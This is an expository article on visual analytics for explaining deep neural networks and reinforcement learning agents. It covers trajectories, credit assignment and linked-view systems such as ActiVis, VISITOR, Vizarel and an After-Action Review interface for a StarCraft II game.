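# Visual analytics for explaining deep networks and sequential decision models

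## Deep networks, trajectories and interactive visual analysis

Visual analytics combines automatic computation with interactive displays so that a person can analyze data and draw conclusions. A growing number of visualization researchers have applied it to deep neural networks since about 2016. A deep network can hold millions of unlabeled learned numbers, and even the engineers who trained it often cannot explain its mistakes. A visual analytics system records the network's inputs, outputs and intermediate computations. It then sorts, groups or compresses these records and displays the result for an analyst to select, filter and compare. Usually the analyst wants to find out what the network has learned or why it gave a certain output.

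Most of these systems explain networks that take one input and return one output, such as a label for a photograph. A smaller number explain sequential decision models, such as game-playing programs and robot controllers, which act repeatedly and whose actions affect their later inputs. Analysts of these models have to study trajectories, which are ordered records of observations, actions and rewards that can run to thousands of steps.

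### How a deep network works

A neuron, the smallest part of a deep network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function to produce its activation. For example, a neuron might have inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a common function that replaces negative sums with zero. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. If the second input drops to 0, the sum and the activation are both 1. This neuron responds to the first input only when the second is absent or weak. Even that behavior is a little awkward to put into words, and a large network has many thousands of neurons.

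Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw features, such as pixel values. Each hidden layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input, and the output layer gives the result, which for a classifier is normally one probability per class. A layer's activations form a vector, so a layer of 512 neurons maps every input to a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space. In *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) single out the last hidden layer as especially interesting because the output layer computes the prediction directly from it.

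To set the weights, the training algorithm feeds in a batch of examples and measures the error with a loss function L. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes as each weight w increases. The algorithm moves each weight a small step against the gradient, w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the step size, and repeats the process over many batches. Engineers usually save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. After training, the gradient of an output with respect to an input pixel estimates how strongly that pixel affects the output, and a family of explanation methods starts from this quantity.

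Three kinds of network matter most for visual analytics. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Zeiler and Fergus projected the features learned by such networks back into pixels to show what each layer detects, and Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, credit this work with popularising visualization among machine learning researchers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it computes its hidden state hₜ, a vector that serves as its memory, from the previous hidden state and the new input. The best-known variety is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A transformer computes attention weights for each input, which control how much each element of a sequence draws on every other element.

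Sequential decision models reuse these parts. The Deep Q-Network, an early system for playing video games, is a convolutional network, and its successor A3C adds an LSTM on top of a convolutional network.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains models to act. At step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, which fully describes the situation. The model receives an observation oₜ, which may show only part of that state. Its policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the model takes one action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ, a single number, and moves to state sₜ₊₁. An episode is one trajectory from a start state to an end state. An agent is the model together with its means of acting in the environment.

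A training set for photographs contains the right label for each one. Reinforcement learning has no such list of right actions, and the algorithm works from rewards, which may arrive long after the action that earned them. It therefore needs a quantity that looks ahead. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode, with later ones usually discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = Σ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

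The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Some textbooks write the reward for action aₜ as rₜ₊₁, but the sum is the same. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Suppose that a robot works in a corridor of three cells, with a loading bay at the right end, a shelf at the left end and an empty cell between them. It has to fetch a parcel from the shelf. Picking up the parcel earns 4, the move that brings it into the bay earns 10, and every other move costs 1. The robot's camera shows only the cell in which it stands. With γ = 0.9, a successful episode looks like this:

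| Step t | State sₜ | Observation oₜ | Action aₜ | Reward rₜ | Return Gₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in the bay, no parcel | bay | left | −1 | 7.172 |
| 1 | in the middle, no parcel | empty cell | left | −1 | 9.08 |
| 2 | at the shelf, no parcel | full shelf | pick up | 4 | 11.2 |
| 3 | at the shelf, with parcel | empty shelf | right | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | in the middle, with parcel | empty cell | right | 10 | 10 |

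The returns are easiest to compute backward from the end. G₄ is 10, G₃ is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, G₂ is 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2, and so on back to the start. Without discounting, the episode earns 11. If the robot's network had estimated the value of the first state at 6.5, that estimate could still be right even though this episode's discounted return was 7.172, because a state's value is the average return over all the ways the episode might have gone.

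The observation is the same at steps 1 and 4, but the correct actions are opposite. A policy that depends only on the current observation therefore cannot reliably choose correctly at both steps. A recurrent network can if its hidden state retains some information about earlier steps.

### What a chart of scores leaves out

Two trained networks could both complete this episode and earn 11, one by learning to turn back once the shelf is empty and the other by learning a fixed routine of two steps left, a grab and two steps right. They would look identical on a chart of reward, but if the corridor were one cell longer, the second robot would grab where there is nothing to pick up.

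Accuracy has the same defect. A classifier that gets 950 of 1,000 images right may have scattered its 50 errors evenly, or it may have made all 50 in the one class that its users care about. An engineer who suspects this can plot accuracy by class, and then by lighting, camera or time of day. But each of those charts suits a question that somebody thought of beforehand, and with a deep network the difficulty is often that nobody yet knows the right question. (For deciding which of two networks scores higher on an agreed test, a fixed chart is perfectly good, and much quicker.)

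Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Analytics*, made the general case for the field before deep learning took off. They argued that fully automatic analysis works reliably only on problems that are already well defined and well understood, and that people cannot see how it reached a result, which is a serious problem when the result is wrong. Ordinary line and bar charts also fail, because data with hundreds of dimensions have no natural layout on a flat screen. They proposed combining automatic analysis with visual displays, so that algorithms do as much of the work as they can and people use the displays to handle what can't be automated. In their account, this combination also distinguishes visual analytics from information visualization in general, which need not involve an analysis task or advanced algorithms.

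### The visual analytics loop

Keim's process has four stages: data, model, visualization and knowledge. In *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics*, Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues (2014) kept the first three as the computer's side and expanded the human side into three nested loops. In the exploration loop, an analyst acts on the system and observes the response. In the verification loop, the analyst steers this exploration towards evidence for or against a hypothesis. In the knowledge generation loop, the analyst forms hypotheses from prior knowledge and accepts new knowledge once the evidence seems trustworthy.

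The word "model" can be confusing here because Sacha and colleagues use it for anything a computer derives from data, from a single statistic to a clustering. When the object of study is a neural network, there are two models: the network itself and the model derived from its activations, which enter the loop as data.

The corridor robot example shows how the stages fit together. An analyst records a few hundred episodes and uses an algorithm to make a projection, a layout of the hidden states as points in a plane with similar states close together. She colours the points by observation and notices that those for "empty cell" form two separate clumps. Sacha and colleagues call this a finding, an observation not yet interpreted in terms of the problem. She selects each clump and sees that one contains the steps on the way out and the other the steps on the way back. She infers that the hidden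 state may store whether the robot has the parcel. This interpretation is an insight, but it is still a hypothesis because the evidence for it is weak.

This explanation might well be false, because a network that only counts its steps would also separate step 1 from step 4 and produce the same two clumps. She can't tell from the picture which explanation is right, but she can test them in a longer corridor. If the robot walks on to the shelf and turns back only when the shelf is empty, that rules out step-counting. She would still have to vary other things before concluding that the network tracks the parcel itself.

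*The Visual Analytics Process*, from the European research project VisMaster, treats alternating between visual and automatic analysis as characteristic of visual analytics. An analyst who starts from a display has to confirm the resulting hypotheses by automatic analysis, and one who starts from an automatic result uses displays to check it. This reveals misleading intermediate results early.

Designers of such systems mostly follow a rule from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He had rediscovered this principle in ten projects. The overview shows the entire collection, zooming and filtering narrow it down, and clicking on an item shows its details. Shneiderman wanted the display to respond to a filter in under a tenth of a second, even with tens of thousands of items on screen, and users to narrow the collection to a few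 dozen items before reading details. He also listed three tasks that people quote less often: relating items to one another, extracting a selection for use elsewhere, and keeping a history of the user's steps, which most prototypes at the time did not do.

Keim and co-authors extended the rule in 2006 to "Analyse first, show the important, zoom/filter, analyse further, details-on-demand". Analysis has to come first for trajectories because there are too many steps to show at once. Ten thousand episodes of five hundred steps contain five million steps, and an overview with one dot for each would be a solid blot. An algorithm therefore has to select or summarise the data before it is displayed. The analyst then depends on the algorithm's measure of importance, and will miss whatever scores low on it unless she looks for it.

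### Sixty-seven systems and five kinds of explanation

La Rosa and colleagues give the fullest account of how these ideas apply to deep networks. They collected 196 papers and kept 67, each describing one system. A system had to let users interact with the data or the network, and it had to involve a deep network or at least have been tested on one. It also had to help explain what the network has learned, how or why it makes a prediction, or which parts of the input most influence that prediction. These rules excluded static pictures, teaching tools that run simplified simulations, and dashboards that only monitor performance. At least two members of the team read every paper.

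They sorted the systems by the kind of explanation on offer.

| Kind of explanation | Question it addresses | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Where is the model focusing when it computes this prediction? | 40 |
| Learned features | What has the model learned during training? | 22 |
| Explanation by examples | Which samples does the model treat as similar? | 7 |
| Counterfactuals | What would have to change for a different outcome? | 8 |
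| Model behaviour | How does the model react in a given kind of situation? | 13 |

The counts add up to more than 67 because one system can offer several kinds. The last count is uncertain, as the review gives 13 in one place and 18 in another.

Feature attribution assigns a score to each part of the input. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels. They may come from gradients or from erasing parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. Explanations based on learned features attach a concept to a neuron, a group of neurons or a layer in the network, often by showing the images that activate it most. Explanation by examples finds training samples that the network represents in nearly the same way as the current input, and leaves the user to work out what they have in common. A counterfactual is an input that is as close as possible to the real one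 but leads to a different prediction.

Model behaviour is the loosest of the five categories. La Rosa and colleagues introduced it because many systems looked for patterns across a large number of inputs, activations and outputs, and no existing category covered them. It includes systems that reconstruct a reinforcement learning agent's policy. They argue that an attribution score for one step is not enough to do this, because a policy draws on earlier experience and is often directed at later outcomes. These systems therefore combine several techniques, including clustering of trajectory segments and algorithms that align sequences of unequal length.

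Of the 67 systems, 37 only let users look at precomputed results. Another 20 let them change the input, and 10 let them change the network, for example by using a different set of attention weights. The reviewers judged that only six systems supported verifying a hypothesis as well as exploration. In the corridor robot example, most of the systems would help an analyst find the two clumps, but few would help her rule out the step-counter. Most of the systems (57) are intended for people who design or train networks, and the other 10 are for people with little or no knowledge of deep learning. About a third came with public source code, and few had been evaluated in a quantitative user study.

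Two earlier surveys, both from 2018, cover some of the same material. *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (Choo and Liu, 2018) is a short overview that divides the field's aims into understanding, diagnosing and refining models. La Rosa and colleagues count 18 works discussed in it. The survey by Hohman and colleagues (2018) is broader, including static visualizations and machine learning venues, and organizes the material by why, who, what, how, when and where. Most of the work it found concerned convolutional networks and images. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) reviews 143 papers from 2016 to 2022, 81 of them specifically on deep learning, and sorts them by type of input data: tables, sequences, arrays, graphs and mixtures of modalities. It has no separate type for trajectories.

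In the most recent systematic count, *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified between 128 and 136 papers on model visualization (the abstract and the text differ) from the main IEEE visualization conferences of 2010 to 2024, and coded 331 figures. Most figures show results, typically as statistical charts of performance. Fewer show mechanism, meaning a model's structure or internal states. Work on mechanism is less common in recent papers than in older ones, although it attracts a disproportionate share of citations. Work on how models change over time has also declined. Language models did much of the coding, and their agreement with human labels was between 0.74 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, so small differences between categories mean little. Coding errors are less likely to explain the broad tilt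 towards results, which are less useful than mechanism for understanding why an agent acted as it did.

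## Why trajectories are harder to explain than single inputs

An engineer explaining an image classifier normally has a test set, a fixed collection of labelled images that the network did not see in training. She can run any version of the network on these images, sort them by label and pick out the errors. The images stay the same whatever the network outputs. In a sequential decision model, each output affects the next input, which causes problems for methods that work well on classifiers.

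### No fixed test set

As Metz, Bykovets and colleagues point out in *VISITOR* (2023), which presents a visual analytics system for studying agents, the analyst fully controls only the start states. After that, the policy and the environment determine which states occur. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the policy has access to the full state, then the probability of a trajectory is

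p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The policy enters this product once per step, so a small change to it can have a large effect on a long episode. Suppose two policies start from the same state of a game without randomness, and at each step there is a 1% chance, independent of the other steps, that they choose different actions. The chance that their trajectories are still identical after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 50% for 69 steps, about 13% for 200, and under 1% for 500.

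When two classifiers disagree on 1% of 10,000 test images, an analyst can compare their outputs on the same 100 images. Once the trajectories of two policies diverge, the records may contain no later state that both policies reached, so the analyst can't look up what the other policy did in the same situation. Assuming that disagreements occur independently at each step is crude, because real policies tend to differ in particular kinds of situation. Two policies that differ only in a rare situation may follow the same trajectory for a long time. Some differences are also harmless, since going left and then up often leads to the same place as going up and then left.

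Any explanation drawn from recorded episodes depends on which episodes were recorded. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) discuss methods that learn from stored episodes which steps matter most to the final reward. They write that the faithfulness of these methods depends heavily on the quality of the stored episodes, and that the methods are poor at judging states that don't appear in those episodes.

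Collecting more episodes is easy in a game but may be impossible in a hospital. A fixed set of existing patient records contains only the states that doctors' choices led to, and a new policy might lead patients to states that aren't in the records.

### No obvious way to group states

La Rosa and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one input, from global explanations, which cover a wide range of inputs and often a whole dataset. For a classifier, an analyst can often get a global explanation by averaging local ones. Suppose an attribution method gives, for each of 500 photographs of ambulances, the share of the total score that falls on the background. The mean share roughly measures how much the network relies on the background to recognise an ambulance. Averaging works here because the photographs are already grouped by label and the network has the same task in each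 one.

States come without such labels, and Metz and colleagues see no obvious function for aggregating them. For the parcel-fetching corridor robot, grouping by observation puts steps 1 and 4 together, although they call for opposite moves. Grouping by return also puts them together, because their returns, 9.08 and 10, are close. Grouping by action separates them, but in a larger game the group "right" would mix steps where the agent chases something with steps where it flees. Grouping by step number fails when episodes differ in length, because the steps no longer correspond.

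Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found eight works that cluster states to explain a policy, with no shared criterion for the clustering. One uses attention maps, and another combines the agent's action, the value function and how states follow one another in time. An average over such clusters therefore depends partly on the clustering method, unlike an average over images labelled "ambulance".

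### Distant causes and late rewards

Consecutive states usually resemble each other, so a long episode contains less evidence than the same number of independent steps. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of ρ and the correlation falls off geometrically with distance, an average over n steps is about as precise as one over n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent steps. With ρ = 0.95, 2,000 steps give about the same precision as 51 independent ones.

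Because of this correlation, Metz and colleagues conclude, like La Rosa and colleagues, that explaining single steps is not enough. The cause of an outcome may lie hundreds of steps before it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a small example. An agent chooses between two actions in every state. It earns 1 if it reaches a particular end state and 0 otherwise, and the first action alone determines which reward it gets. Every later action is optimal, because no alternative would have earned more, but none affects the result. An attribution map for the last step could be accurate and still not explain why the agent succeeded.

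The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, but plotting it along an episode can fail to reveal the decisive step. If an agent has learned to always begin with a′ and there is no discounting, V is 1 at the start and at every later step, and so is Q for each action taken. The advantage is therefore 0 throughout. The first step stands out only if the analyst also considers the action that the agent did not take. Q(s₀, a″) is 0, so the gap between the two actions is 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step.

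To explain a trajectory, an analyst needs both a record of what the agent did and an estimate of what would have happened if it had acted differently. If that estimate comes from the agent's own network, it may be inaccurate for actions the agent seldom tried.

An analyst can identify a misclassified photograph by comparing the model's prediction with the label. Errors in a trajectory are harder to locate, because in many tasks the agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. In a failed episode of 2,000 steps, every reward may be zero, so the analyst can tell that the episode failed but not which steps caused the failure.

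Late rewards also make training harder. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how delay dilutes the signal, so it only weakly affects states far from the reward. Discounting weakens the signal further. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that is 200 steps ahead adds about 1.34 (10 × 0.99²⁰⁰) to the return. The network's value estimates may well be least reliable early in an episode, where a distant cause would be.

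### Missing information and parallel records

According to Metz and colleagues, an agent's view is usually partial, like the corridor robot's, especially outside simulations, where something may block the view or the right sensor may be missing. Even in a simple game, the view is partial if the network receives one frame at a time. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so the same frame can require a move to the left or to the right.

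The information that distinguishes the corridor robot's two visits to the empty cell must be in its memory, which a heatmap over the input image cannot show.

The video an analyst watches can also differ greatly from the agent's input, for instance when the agent receives a list of numbers instead of an image. The analyst might then conclude that the agent swerved to avoid an obstacle that was never in its input.

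To catch either mistake, the analyst needs two records of the same episode: the visible states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and the internal states z₀, z₁, z₂, …, where zₜ is the network's activations at step t. Metz and colleagues treat relating these two sequences as a separate challenge. A classifier also produces activations for each input image, but the order of the images does not matter. In an episode, order matters in both sequences, and they can change at different rates. When a new level begins, the screen may change completely while the activations barely change, because the agent continues the same routine. At another point, a few pixels may change while the activations change sharply. The analyst has to check whether such a sharp change marks a switch to a different strategy or has no effect on the action.

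### Fifty thousand states

For one part of their study, Metz and colleagues collected five episodes from each of five checkpoints of an agent that was learning the game Seaquest. They describe episodes in such games as spanning thousands of steps. At 2,000 steps each, the 25 episodes would contain 50,000 states. A person who looked at each state for one second would need almost 14 hours to view them all, and they cover only one agent and one training run.

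The number of states is only part of the problem, because somebody also has to devise a way to group them and find the errors before deciding which to inspect. The standard validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also has 50,000 images, but researchers can sort them by class and by error and inspect a few dozen.

Playing the episodes as video is much faster. Atari games run at 60 frames a second and agents commonly choose an action every fourth frame, so 50,000 steps take about 56 minutes to watch at normal speed. A person could watch all of that, but 15 decisions a second is too fast to examine any one of them.

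Practitioners nevertheless often analysed an agent's behaviour only by watching videos. Before presenting their design, Metz and colleagues interviewed experts with several years' experience of designing and training agents about how they evaluated them. The experts relied on metrics, such as accumulated reward and training loss, and on looking at the agent's behaviour. Existing software for tracking experiments covered the metrics well, but the analysis of behaviour was underdeveloped.

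None of the experts regularly used attribution maps, and they had applied them only to a few special cases. They generally considered the maps valuable, but doubts came up about their validity. They also expected little from inspecting individual activation values.

These interviews are weak evidence about the profession. The interviewees were also among the eight participants in the later evaluation of the system, and the researchers used the interviews to confirm a list of tasks they had already drafted. Habits may also have changed since 2023. But the habits the experts described make sense given the difficulties. A video shows thousands of steps quickly and in order. A reward curve shows where something happened, as long as rewards are not too sparse. An attribution map explains one step, and the analyst must already know which step to examine.

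### How far other researchers agree

Researchers outside visualization recognise many of these difficulties, though usually only one or two at a time. Cheng and colleagues also find that methods for scoring parts of the observation often explain low-level features rather than the higher-level decision. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), on reinforcement learning in healthcare, similarly argues that SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate the influence of input features by varying them, are limited in capturing dependencies across a long trajectory. It adds that newer methods do summarise trajectories or pick out important decisions, but many were designed for synthetic environments and transfer poorly to noisy clinical data.

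*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) argues that most explanation methods neglect the order of events because they were designed for supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples. It proposes explaining an action by the outcomes expected at each later time step.

Saulières's count supports this diagnosis. Of the works in the survey, 176 explain a policy as a whole, 90 explain a single action, and only 13 explain a particular sequence of interactions between an agent and its environment. Saulières suspects that this imbalance reflects the influence of research on classifiers, where nearly all methods explain either one decision or the whole model, and nothing in between corresponds to an episode. The survey defines partially observable problems, but its list of the field's needs covers comparing and testing explanation methods and building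 interfaces for them, and doesn't address what makes trajectories hard to explain.

Visualization researchers seem to be the main ones addressing the volume of data and the matching of behaviour with activations, perhaps because both are problems more for a person at a screen than for an algorithm. Saulières lists only ten works that explain policies by visual analysis, five of which offer an interactive set of tools. The list omits VISITOR, so the true number is somewhat higher, but it is still a small fraction of the 176.

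## Linked views from overview to single decision

An analyst needs to see several kinds of data to relate an agent's behaviour to its activations, and no single chart can show them all. Even a classifier has inputs, activations and outputs to compare. Designers usually give each kind of data its own display and link the displays, so that selecting an item in one highlights it in the others. These linked views are the most common design in visual analytics for deep networks.

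### Shared identifiers and prepared summaries

Linking works only if every record has an identifier that all the displays share, such as the number of a test image. If an analyst draws a loop around forty points in a scatterplot of activations, for example, the program sends their identifiers to the other displays. A gallery outlines the forty images, and a bar chart of predicted classes colours the part of each bar that they account for. If she filters instead, the displays show only the selected records. For details on demand, she selects one point and the program fetches its complete record.

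Linking a display of activations to a display of labels lets an analyst check whether inputs with similar activations also share a wrong label, which she couldn't do from either display alone. But some displays have no mark for a single input. A diagram of a network's structure has one box per layer, so clicking a box selects a layer, and the program also needs a choice of inputs before it can look up any activations.

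The displays also have to respond quickly. For five million inputs, one layer of 512 neurons produces 2.56 billion activations, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. That is too much to search while an analyst waits, so designers compute summaries in advance and show individual records only for a sample.

### ActiVis

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed *ActiVis*, a system of this kind, with over 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook and deployed it on the company's machine learning platform. Some of these people liked to follow single examples whose correct label they knew, while others compared groups, such as all the articles on one topic. ActiVis had to support both approaches for datasets that often reached billions of rows.

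The system has four displays. The first is a graph of the model, often with more than a hundred nodes, in which rectangles stand for operations and circles for the data passing between them. Clicking a circle, typically the one for the last hidden layer, opens two displays of that layer's activations. One is a matrix with a column for each neuron and a row for each input or group of inputs, where darker dots mean stronger activations. The other is a t-SNE projection of the activations. The fourth display shows inputs as small squares, sorted by true class, with correct classifications on the left and errors on the right. A square's fill shows its true class and its border the predicted one. If many errors within a class have the same border colour, the network confuses that class with one particular other.

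Hovering over a square adds the input to the matrix as a temporary row, and clicking keeps it there. Hovering over a group's row highlights the members of that group in the projection.

The rows for groups are averages. Let A be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let S be a table of ones and zeros that records which inputs belong to which groups. The product SᵀA adds up the activations of each group's members, and dividing by the size of the group gives the average. Here is a case with four inputs, two neurons and two overlapping groups:

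| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | In group P | In group Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Group P averages 0.9 and 0.1, and group Q averages 0.5 and 0.5. The computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and Kahng and colleagues report that it takes roughly as long as testing the model. To save more time and space, developers name the few layers worth storing, and the panel of squares holds a sample of about 1,000 inputs. Users can add their own test cases to the panel. Defining a new group is slower because the system has to load the dataset to find the group's members.

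Kahng and colleagues illustrate the system with an imaginary user, Susan, who has trained a network to sort questions into six types. She opens the last hidden layer. The six classes have clearly different patterns in the matrix, but their points overlap in the projection, so she looks for errors. Many questions about numbers appear in the error column with the border colour of the "description" class. She hovers over them and notices that they often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She then defines a group of all the questions that begin this way and sees no clear pattern in its row of the matrix. She takes this as a sign that the network has not learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question, and trains more models.

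Susan's last inference is weaker than the rest because the group contains questions of several types, so its average would look blurred even if the network separated the types perfectly. Group Q in the table has the same problem, since its average of 0.5 and 0.5 describes none of its four members. Susan could have hovered over the group's row and looked at the projection. If the highlighted points form separate clusters by type, the network probably does distinguish the types.

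The designers also found that averages had limits. When a researcher asked for more detail, the designers first tried adding the variance and distribution of each neuron's activations. Others warned that these summaries could mislead because they might miss patterns involving many neurons at once, so the designers added the projection.

Three Facebook employees then tried ActiVis on their own text models in hour-long sessions. One, a data scientist, found neurons that never activated and texts that seemed very different but had similar activations. She decided to change some training settings. Kahng and colleagues do not report whether her model improved, so the session is evidence that users can get ideas from the displays, but it provides little evidence about whether those ideas are right.

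### Which charts, and how many screens

La Rosa and colleagues found that custom charts were the most common type across their 67 systems, followed by heatmaps and node-link diagrams, which draw items as dots and relations as lines. Many of the custom charts extend standard ones. Few systems used treemaps or box plots.

They also counted "visual environments", such as the separate pages of a web-based system. One page can hold several linked views, so the count measures how much a user has to move around and not how many charts there are. Among the 40 systems for feature attribution, it varied with the type of input:

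| Input data | Systems | Visual environments | Typical charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 15 | mostly one | node-link diagrams |
| Images | 12 | mostly three or more | heatmaps (in all 12) |
| Time series | 9 | mostly three or more | line charts, projections |
| Several types together | 4 | one in two systems, at least four in the others | standard charts only |

The groups are small, and three of the reviewers judged the richness of each environment by eye, but the difference between text and the next two rows makes sense. A sentence fits on one line, and a designer can attach scores and links directly to its words, whereas an image or a long series takes up much of the screen before the designer adds anything. An Atari episode has both difficulties because it is a sequence of images with several time series attached.

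### One time cursor for everything

For a trajectory, the shared identifier is a pair of numbers, the episode and the step. The usual layout puts a timeline of reward or value next to a replay of the environment and a bar chart of the action probabilities. Moving a cursor along the timeline updates the replay and the bar chart to the selected step. An analyst who notices a dip in value can move the cursor there to see the frame at that step and the probability the policy assigned to each action.

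For the corridor robot, the timeline shows the two visits to the empty cell separately, and the tallest bar in the action chart is "left" for one visit and "right" for the other.

Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, built a prototype called Vizarel along these lines. One of their examples is a pendulum whose controller receives no image, only the sine and cosine of the angle and the speed of rotation. Vizarel plots these numbers over time, and hovering over a step brings up a picture of the pendulum at that step. The analyst gets the picture she finds easy to read without losing sight of what the agent actually received. (VISITOR also links its reward display to its other views.)

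Vizarel also shows a projection of the replay buffer, the store of past steps that some algorithms learn from. Consecutive steps may lie far apart in the projection, so selecting a point plots its trajectory in time order. Drawing a loop around a group of points shows the distribution of their actions or rewards.

The trajectory plot shows the size of the temporal-difference error. In its simplest form, this error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward plus the network's discounted value estimate for the next state, minus its estimate for the current state. In the robot example, the network estimated the first state's value at 6.5, and the robot receives −1 for moving left. If the network estimates 9 for the next state and the discount factor is 0.9, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 9 − 6.5 = 0.6. A large error marks a step where successive estimates are inconsistent, and the analyst can move the cursor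 there to see why.

Designers still use this layout for newer agents. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides a replay tool with a suite of over 360 text-based game tasks for language models. On 303 of these tasks, the weaker of two models averaged 72.8 turns per episode and the stronger 23.9. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suspect that the weaker model spends many turns repeating unproductive actions, and they recommend using the replay tool to trace such differences to individual decisions. In *ARE* (2025), a platform for running and testing agents, developers can jump back to an event on the timeline, edit it and replay the scenario from there.

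### The After-Action Review interface

Users can move a cursor to any step, but it doesn't help them choose which step to examine. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues address this problem in *Why did my AI agent lose?* (2021) for people who know a game well but have no expertise in machine learning. They start from After-Action Review, a procedure the US Army introduced in the 1970s, in which reviewers establish what was supposed to happen, what happened and why.

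Their game, Tug-of-War, runs on the StarCraft II engine. Two AI players fight along a top lane and a bottom lane, and each has two bases, called Nexuses. A decision point occurs every 30 seconds, when each player can buy buildings that produce troops or structures that raise its income. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's Nexuses. If all four Nexuses survive 40 decision points, the player whose Nexus has the lowest health loses.

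The agent looks two steps ahead before it buys anything. One network quickly scores the possible actions so that the agent can discard the poor ones. A second network predicts the next state from a pair of actions, one for each player. A third network estimates the chance of winning from each state at the end of the resulting search tree, and the agent passes these estimates back up the tree to rank its current options.

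The interface divides the review into three levels:

| Level | Displays | What the user writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Timeline charts of Nexus health, troops in each lane, and the estimated win chance of each action | Which decisions look worth investigating |
| Decision | Replay, and a summary that compares the agent's prediction with the actual events | What the agent should do, then what it did |
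| Explanation | Look-ahead tree with one row per action, with most rows collapsed | Why it happened, and what to change |

(DQNViz, a 2018 system for agents that play Atari games, also works at several levels of detail.)

Tabatabai and colleagues demonstrate the interface with a fictional analyst, Jane, who reviews a game that the agent lost. The health chart shows that the agent's bottom-lane Nexus suddenly loses health from decision point 13. In the chart of bottom-lane troops, the enemy starts to pull ahead around point 11. Jane selects that point and reads in the summary that the enemy bought nine Marines, although the agent had predicted a single Immortal, a different kind of troop. She writes that she expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane, but the replay shows it buying in the top lane.

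Jane opens the tree for point 12. Most of the agent's options have an estimated win chance of 98 to 99%, and many of them are in the bottom lane. She concludes that the top-lane purchase left the bottom lane vulnerable and led to the loss, and recommends more training on similar situations.

Jane followed the links from a lost game to one purchase, but her explanation is still a hypothesis. She did not rerun the game with a purchase in the bottom lane, and the nine Marines might have won anyway. The main fault may instead be in the agent's estimates rather than its choice of lane. Nearly every option in the tree scores 98 or 99%, so the order among them means little. The chart of win chances also supports this diagnosis, because the estimates were high for most of the game and began to swing only at point 13, when the Nexus was already losing health. If Jane had relied on those estimates,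 she would have started her search too late. The troop and health charts record the game itself, so an error in the agent's networks cannot distort them.

Jane then looks for bugs at point 13. Two options there differ by one Marine, the least powerful unit, yet the estimated win chances are 98.7% and 0.5%. She blames the network that predicts the next state. She may be right, but an erratic network for estimating the chance of winning at the final stage could produce the same numbers. She could settle this by expanding both rows and comparing the predicted states. If the states are nearly identical, the next-state prediction does not explain the difference in win chances.

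### What linked views cost

Each extra display takes time to learn, leaves less screen space for the others, and divides the analyst's attention. A shared cursor saves her from hunting for the same step in four charts, but she still has to remember what she saw in the first while she reads the fourth.

*Guidelines for Using Multiple Views in Information Visualization* (Baldonado, Woodruff and Kuchinsky, 2000) gives eight rules for deciding when to use several views. Simon Fraser University's lecture slides *Multiple views* include two of them: use multiple views when the attributes are diverse, and make sure that the views bring out correlations or disparities. The two troop charts in Tug-of-War clearly meet the second rule, since the disparity between the lanes gave Jane her lead.

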